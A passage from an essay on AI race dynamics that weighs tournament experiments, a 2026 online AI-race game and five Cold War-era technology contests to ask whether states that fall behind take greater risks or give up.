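### Who takes risks

People and firms that fall behind may also take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han report in their review of earlier tournament experiments that people often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. But the results also vary with the rules, the participants' gender and whether they had won or lost before.

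A laggard's chance of overtaking by taking a risk depends partly on whether both sides' gambles succeed or fail together. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied this in *Risk-taking tournaments* with a model and a laboratory experiment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laggard is 2 points behind and can try a new method that is equally likely to add or subtract 5 points. If the frontrunner plays safe, the laggard has an even chance of overtaking. But if the method works for both or for neither, the frontrunner can stay 2 points ahead by trying it too. If the outcomes are independent, a frontrunner that copies the gamble still loses one time in four, when its own attempt fails and the laggard's succeeds.

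In AI, a laggard's gamble could make the frontrunner take risks as well. If Chinese developers bet on an unproven training method, American ones might feel they had to adopt it before anyone understood it. If the Chinese bet on something the Americans couldn't easily copy, such as an unusual kind of chip, the Americans could take a different gamble, but it would protect them less than copying would.

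Weightlifting provides unusually good evidence on risk-taking because competitors must announce the weight they will try to lift, which lets researchers separate the risk an athlete chose from the result. A heavier weight brings a better result if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while the leaders and those far behind were more cautious.

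Stafford and colleagues' model produces the same pattern, in which a laggard with some chance of winning is more dangerous than one with none. The weightlifting evidence is the best real-world support for the model so far. Still, a weightlifter who fails mostly hurts his own ranking. He also knows fairly well what he can lift, while a state deploying a new kind of AI would know much less about the odds.

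Fund managers compete in a similar way, because investors tend to move their money to the funds with the best results each year. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) found that funds doing badly by mid-year tended to increase the volatility of their investments more than funds doing well. This looks like the gambling for resurrection described earlier, since the managers were risking other people's money. But as with golf, the result didn't hold up under closer measurement. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily returns instead of monthly ones and found no such effect.

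### An AI race between pairs of strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports the experiment closest to the AI debate, but its title overstates the results.

The researchers recruited people online, paired them, and asked them to act as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

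Each Unsafe move increased the player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so losers kept their earnings from each round however often they had chosen Unsafe.

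Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected general willingness to take risks to predict people's choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played.

Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of players in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant effect of maximum risk.

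#### Did falling behind matter?

The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. It estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) changed with a player's position in the race, and lets that effect depend on what both players had just done.

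When both players had last chose Safe, the coefficient for race position was −0.296, which means that each extra step ahead reduced the odds of Unsafe by about 26%. A player who was behind was therefore more likely to choose Unsafe. But the paper's other coefficients imply a different result after other moves:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of Unsafe |
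| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of position reverses, with players who were ahead becoming more likely to choose Unsafe again. The last two rows probably cover most of the decisions, since people chose Unsafe more than half the time. The effect of position differs with the player's own last move, and that difference is statistically significant (0.466, p = 0.011), but this doesn't establish that the positive effects in the last two rows differ from zero.

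The negative effect in the top row is also fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the analysis doesn't control for a player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. If it doesn't let the effect of position vary with the last moves, being ahead is associated with slightly *more* Unsafe play, though not significantly.

That last result could arise because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who like choosing Unsafe will often be in front. Accounting for players' first choice removes some of this bias, but probably not all. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis doesn't isolate cause and effect.

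The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player in an average race position who had last played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen it. This increase was significant in every version of the exploratory analysis. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, it was only about 33% and just missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect a lasting difference between cautious and reckless pairs.

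If the copying is real, a rival's carelessness may be more dangerous than its lead. An American company that visibly skipped safety tests might do more to make Chinese companies skip theirs than a careful American company that was a few months further ahead.

#### Why losing was safe

The rules gave players who fell behind an unusually strong reason to be reckless. A player who was sure to lose had nothing to fear from a setback and earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe. The weak effect of race position is therefore surprising, and suggests that many participants weren't calculating very closely.

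With a maximum risk of 90%, a player could even do better by falling behind on purpose. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe after that. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, the second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90% chance of losing them all, which leaves 11.8 on average. If the second player had also chosen Unsafe in the first round, the players would have tied and averaged only 6.8 points each.

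A real AI disaster, by contrast, could harm the loser, the winner and everyone else. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race would still have reason to avoid an accident in China.

### From players to states

The stakes in these studies are tiny compared with those in a race between countries, where a loser might fear for its independence. Participants in the AI race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5. Golfers play for much more, and Woods won over $60 million in prize money between 1999 and 2006, but that is still only money. Higher stakes don't necessarily make a laggard try harder, since the larger prize in Munich discouraged the weaker students more than the smaller one did. But those students risked only missing out on a prize. A government that dreaded an American victory might behave quite differently, as the opening game-theory example showed.

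States also have more time to catch up than athletes do. A sprinter can't become much stronger during a race, while China can train engineers and build chip factories over a decade. This makes the company studies more relevant than the sports ones, and the company studies give the least support to the idea that falling behind makes rivals give up. Governments also have time to debate a decision and reverse it, although a bad policy can also gain more supporters in that time.

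How people respond to a rival also depends on what they can see. Players in the AI race game saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. Beijing can see which models American companies release, but it often can't see what those companies tested beforehand or are keeping back. If people respond to a rival's visible carelessness, governments may also respond when they only suspect it. The swimmers who couldn't see the next lane didn't react to it, but a government with poor information is unlikely to assume it has no rival.

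None of the competitors in these studies could steal the leader's work, sabotage it or start a war. Lottery players who spent less on tickets kept the points they didn't spend. A state that gave up on outbuilding its rival could use the money it saved to pay for spies, hackers and missiles.

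## What states did when a rival pulled ahead

States that fell behind in earlier technology contests had far more to lose than darts players or people competing for a £5 bonus, and their rulers could also spy, threaten and fight. Historians have studied five of these contests closely enough to show roughly what the trailing state knew about the gap and how it reacted.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

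Soviet spies were collecting bomb secrets before any country had much of a lead. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and its report had reached Moscow by October. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nobody there acted on it because German armies were approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. In early 1945 it still employed at most about 1,000 people, and in May its heads asked for only 400 more.

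Before the United States bombed Hiroshima, Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about the American project, including that a test of a plutonium bomb was planned for July 1945. Knowing about the American lead didn't make Stalin start a crash programme. He started one only after the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, which Holloway thinks surprised him.

Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) issued a decree, signed by Stalin, that put a special committee under Beria in charge of everything from uranium mining to the bomb itself. It also ordered Beria to organise more spying on foreign uranium industries and atomic bombs. The Soviet Union therefore increased its own bomb work and its spying together, rather than treating one as a substitute for the other.

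In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, because the Soviet Union had started with almost none. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. The American attempt to corner the supply made the Soviet bomb more expensive but didn't prevent it.

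The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Klaus Fuchs, the best-known Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, had described the American plutonium bomb in detail. The Carnegie Corporation's summary of Holloway's book (1995) credits him with key information about implosion, the method of setting off the bomb. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen secrets, but more slowly. The essay *Are you really in a race* gives espionage more credit and says the Soviet Union could not have caught up in four years without it.

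Kurchatov and the bomb's chief designer, Yulii Khariton, copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. This was probably also the cautious choice, since the design had already worked. But engineers had to shut down the project's first plutonium reactor for a year, though Holloway doesn't say that haste was the cause. The scientists believed they might be shot or imprisoned if the first test failed, which would have given them little reason to report a safety problem that would cause a delay.

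Stalin did not seek a deal while only the United States had the atomic bomb. He told his colleagues that the Americans would keep trying to intimidate the Soviet Union if they thought they could. He didn't attack either, and he expected the next great war in 20 or 30 years. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and to treat it as a common danger. The historian David Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's idea but came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still thinks that telling Stalin might have made relations less hostile.

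### Germany's battleships

Germany was behind from the start of its naval race with Britain. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 aimed at a fleet with two large ships for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz thought a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would therefore have to accept Germany as an equal empire. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four. Britain responded with a huge programme of its own and new taxes to pay for it (Dirk Bönker, *The Making of a Naval Race*, 1914-1918-online).

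Battleships are hard to hide, and clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Germany had lost the naval race. By 1914 Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, while Germany had 26. By this count, Germany was only four ships short of the 30 it needed to meet Tirpitz's target ratio, which may help explain why its naval leaders found it so hard to admit defeat.

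Germany struggled to raise money for its navy, and critics inside and outside the government wanted to put the army first again. But Tirpitz could veto any agreement with Britain, and shipbuilders, newspapers and nationalist politicians all wanted more ships. Talks failed repeatedly, including when the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. Britain wanted to maintain its naval superiority at lower cost, and Germany wouldn't agree to terms that kept it behind.

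In his memoirs (*England and the German Fleet*, 1920), Tirpitz blamed German diplomacy and British hostility for the worsening relations between Britain and Germany, though he had an obvious interest in blaming others. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think the naval race mattered less to Britain than people once believed, partly because British planners worried more about France and Russia until after 1906.

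Germany didn't attack Britain to stop it from building ships, and many Germans feared that Britain would attack them. Bönker says that losing the naval race contributed to a panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, though the race didn't cause the decision for war in 1914. He considers this panic a necessary condition for the risks Germany took that July. Fearon, as described earlier, puts more weight on the growth of Russian power. Germany's fears about Russia and about its own place in the world could easily have reinforced each other.

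### Soviet missiles and Cuba

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union pretended to be ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", when the country had only a handful. Bluffing gave him some of the benefits of a lead without paying for one, but it also encouraged the Americans to build more missiles.

On 21 October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that Washington knew the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons. *Are you really in a race* describes two Soviet tests as the immediate response, including the largest nuclear explosion in history nine days later. But the Soviets could not have designed and built such a bomb in nine days, so the speech could at most have affected their decision to test it.

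During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States had about 5,100 deliverable nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. Khrushchev had secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba that could reach American cities from there. If he did this to narrow the gap, it is a clear example of a laggard taking a dangerous shortcut.

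He may also have wanted to protect Cuba. At a meeting in 1960, he promised Cuban visitors that he would try to prevent an intervention against their country, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. The United States backed an invasion of Cuba the following year, so he had good reason to expect another. The two motives are compatible, and historians haven't settled how much each mattered. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who studied documents from the Russian defence ministry, emphasise hubris, according to the Wilson Center.

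Whatever the motive, the Soviets planned the Cuban missile deployment carelessly. According to an article on the history site Bunk, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who knew little about missiles, assured Khrushchev that Cuba's foliage would hide them. Another general flew over the island that July and saw too few palm trees to hide the missiles. A Soviet report published by the National Security Archive describes trouble storing the warheads in the tropical climate, moving them and hiding them.

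Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba once he saw that he couldn't win. The Soviet Union then took the slower, safer route of building a large missile force at home. It accepted a limit only after it had caught up, when it and the United States agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers at roughly equal levels.

### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union led the space race at first, launching the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in April 1961. When President Kennedy promised a Moon landing the following month, Soviet officials didn't take him seriously. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, uses a declassified decree to show that they committed to their own landing only on 3 August 1964. They were reluctant partly because the country had more urgent needs, including catching up in missiles. Khrushchev also became less enthusiastic when he heard that a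 landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*.

American progress changed Soviet minds. In May 1964 NASA put a test version of its Apollo spacecraft into orbit. The launch alarmed Soviet managers more than any American announcement had, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Sergei Korolev, the chief rocket designer, used Apollo's progress to press for approval. As with Hiroshima, a rival's visible achievement had more effect than reports of its work.

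The 1964 decree called for a moon landing in 1967 or 1968. That gave Soviet engineers three to four years, while Kennedy had given American engineers at least eight. To save time and money, the Soviet engineers decided not to test the first stage of their N-1 rocket on the ground, although it had 30 engines that had to work together. One of Korolev's deputies resigned in protest. All four N-1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and one destroyed a launch pad less than three weeks before the first Americans landed.

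Soviet managers were more careful with people's lives. In December 1968 they were losing the race to the Moon but had a chance to make two cosmonauts the first people to fly around it, just ahead of Apollo 8. They cancelled the flight because two uncrewed spacecraft that had recently made the trip had serious failures on the way home.

It is hard to say how much discouragement contributed to the Soviet defeat. Military leaders disliked the Moon programme and spent the money on missiles, while rival designers wasted resources on competing rockets. The government approved work on space stations in 1970 but kept launching the N-1 Moon rocket until 1972, three years after the Americans landed. A decree of 21 May 1974 effectively ended the landing programme, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*. Soviet officials had kept the programme secret, which made it easier to stop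 without admitting that they had lost.

### Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles, nicknamed Star Wars. The American lead was still mostly in the future. A Soviet commission concluded that even prototypes of the programme's beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

According to a popular account, SDI helped end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a race it couldn't afford. Yonas, who was SDI's first chief scientist, thinks it played some part (*It's Laboratory or Goodbye*). Podvig largely rejects the account in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, after testing it against the papers of a Soviet official who worked on the defence industry.

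The Soviet Union first responded by copying the Americans. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and weapons in space. But most of the projects were older ones that the defence industry relabelled to secure funding, and few got beyond paper research. Podvig therefore thinks it unlikely that the programmes put measurable strain on the economy. They did lead to some haste, with the government ordering engineers to launch a laser spacecraft, Skif, as early as 1986, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. Skif flew in May 1987 and failed to reach orbit. By then Soviet leaders had cancelled most of its experiments, because testing weapons in space would have undermined their own campaign to ban them.

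By 1987 the Soviet Union had stopped trying to match the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). That year its government approved cheaper plans for getting missiles through an American defence or destroying the defence's satellites. Missiles could, for example, carry decoys or burn their engines for a shorter time. Podvig argues that SDI encouraged the Soviet Union to develop better missiles, the opposite of what SDI's supporters had hoped.

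Soviet leaders also bargained. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, they offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. A year later they signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that did not limit SDI. Podvig thinks they could sign it because by then they had confidence in their countermeasures.

Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative*, thinks Soviet fears lasted longer. Some Soviet officials worried that lasers in orbit could hit targets on the ground without warning, and their government kept linking SDI to talks on long-range weapons until 1989. Podvig's evidence is stronger on what Soviet industry built than on what leaders feared, so both accounts could be largely right. Neither shows that the Soviet Union gave up because it couldn't compete.

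### Did the frontrunner slow down?

The calming argument also requires the frontrunner to ease off once it knows it is ahead. The Manhattan Project is evidence that it may not. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against building one in June 1942, according to *Are you really in a race*. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, nobody could still think it would build one first. The Americans tested their bomb ten weeks later and dropped two on Japan in August. In July, 70 scientists petitioned the government not to use the bomb unless Japan refused to surrender, but they were not objecting to finishing it.

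The United States was still fighting Japan, so it had another reason to continue. But a frontrunner in AI would also have other reasons, since its companies would still want to sell their products.

Early proposals for international control of the bomb failed after the war, even though the American lead seemed enormous. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb, so if a long lead makes a generous deal easier, this should have been an ideal time for one. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the two governments had no substantive discussions about the bomb until United Nations negotiations began in June 1946. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped to use the monopoly to put pressure on Moscow. *Are you really in a race* attributes the failure to both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust.

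Later the United States repeatedly raced against Soviet leads that didn't exist. In the mid-1950s it built more than 2,500 bombers because it feared a large Soviet fleet of long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union had only about 30 of them in 1956. The US Air Force and the CIA then predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1961, but it had only four that year.

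The United States kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The Kennedy administration had come into office unable to rule out a large Soviet build-up, even though intelligence estimates of the Soviet missile force had been falling. In general, a frontrunner can't be sure how long its lead will last, so it always has a reason to extend it.

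The United States eventually stopped adding missiles, while the Soviet Union kept building and caught up. American leaders could accept this because having more missiles than the other side mattered little once each could destroy the other. Of these cases, this is the closest to a frontrunner using its lead to slow down. American leaders today might find it harder to let China catch up in AI if they thought the lead itself kept them safe.

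A frontrunner that stops may also fail to convince its rival that it has stopped. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they broke the treaty and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### When laggards quit

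In all five cases, the state that was behind first responded to the gap by increasing its effort, at least after the leader had achieved something impossible to ignore. What happened later depended partly on what coming second would have meant.

| Contest | What coming second meant for the laggard | What the laggard eventually did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | Relying on American restraint | Built its own bomb within about four years |
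| Battleships | Less influence overseas, but still a powerful army | Kept building after it had lost |
| Missiles | Weakness in every crisis, and perhaps exposure to a first strike | Caught up |
| Moon landing | Lost prestige | Cancelled the programme nearly five years after Apollo 11 |
| SDI | A less reliable nuclear deterrent | Stopped copying and planned countermeasures |

The Soviet cases broadly fit the idea that states give up when second place is tolerable and persist when their survival seems at stake. The Soviet Union abandoned the Moon landing but never accepted a threat to its nuclear deterrent. Germany is an exception because its leaders wouldn't stop even though it could have lived with a smaller navy. Hindsight also makes it easy to conclude that a state persisted because the stakes were high. Stalin, for instance, demanded the bomb as quickly as possible although he didn't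 expect war soon.

None of these lagging states attacked the leading one to stop it from building the technology, although the theory of the commitment problem suggests they might have. The most striking example is the American nuclear monopoly, which the Soviet Union expected to end and could work towards ending. But a weaker state sometimes does attack when it sees no tolerable alternative, as Japan did in 1941.

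Laggards did bargain, but not in the way Aschenbrenner expects. Stalin and Tirpitz both refused to settle from a weak position. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missile launchers once it had caught up, and it stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles depend on limits to SDI once it had a cheap way to counter SDI. These examples suggest that a laggard is more willing to make a deal when it no longer fears its rival's lead.

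### Why nuclear history may mislead about AI

Five cases are very few, and they aren't independent. The Soviet Union was the laggard in four of them, always against the United States and often with the same ministries and designers involved. Historians have studied these contests because both sides competed hard. If a state responds to a rival's lead by quietly deciding not to compete, nobody is likely to call it a race. The cases therefore make laggards look more persistent than they usually are.

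Nuclear weapons also keep most of their value for the second country to build them. In 1962 the Soviet Union had a seventeenth as many deliverable weapons as the United States and could still have killed millions of Americans. A country therefore has good reason to keep pursuing nuclear weapons however far behind it is. The Soviet bomb is a good guide to China's behaviour only if AI also keeps much of its value for the country that comes second.

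Theft might also help a state that is behind in AI more than it helped the Soviet Union build the bomb. Even with Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviet Union needed hundreds of thousands of workers to obtain the uranium and plutonium. A state that steals an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

The Moon landing was closer to a winner-takes-all race, because landing second brings little glory. The Soviet Union eventually quit, but it had lost only prestige and some money. No laggard in these five cases faced a rival whose victory would both threaten its survival and make catching up impossible.
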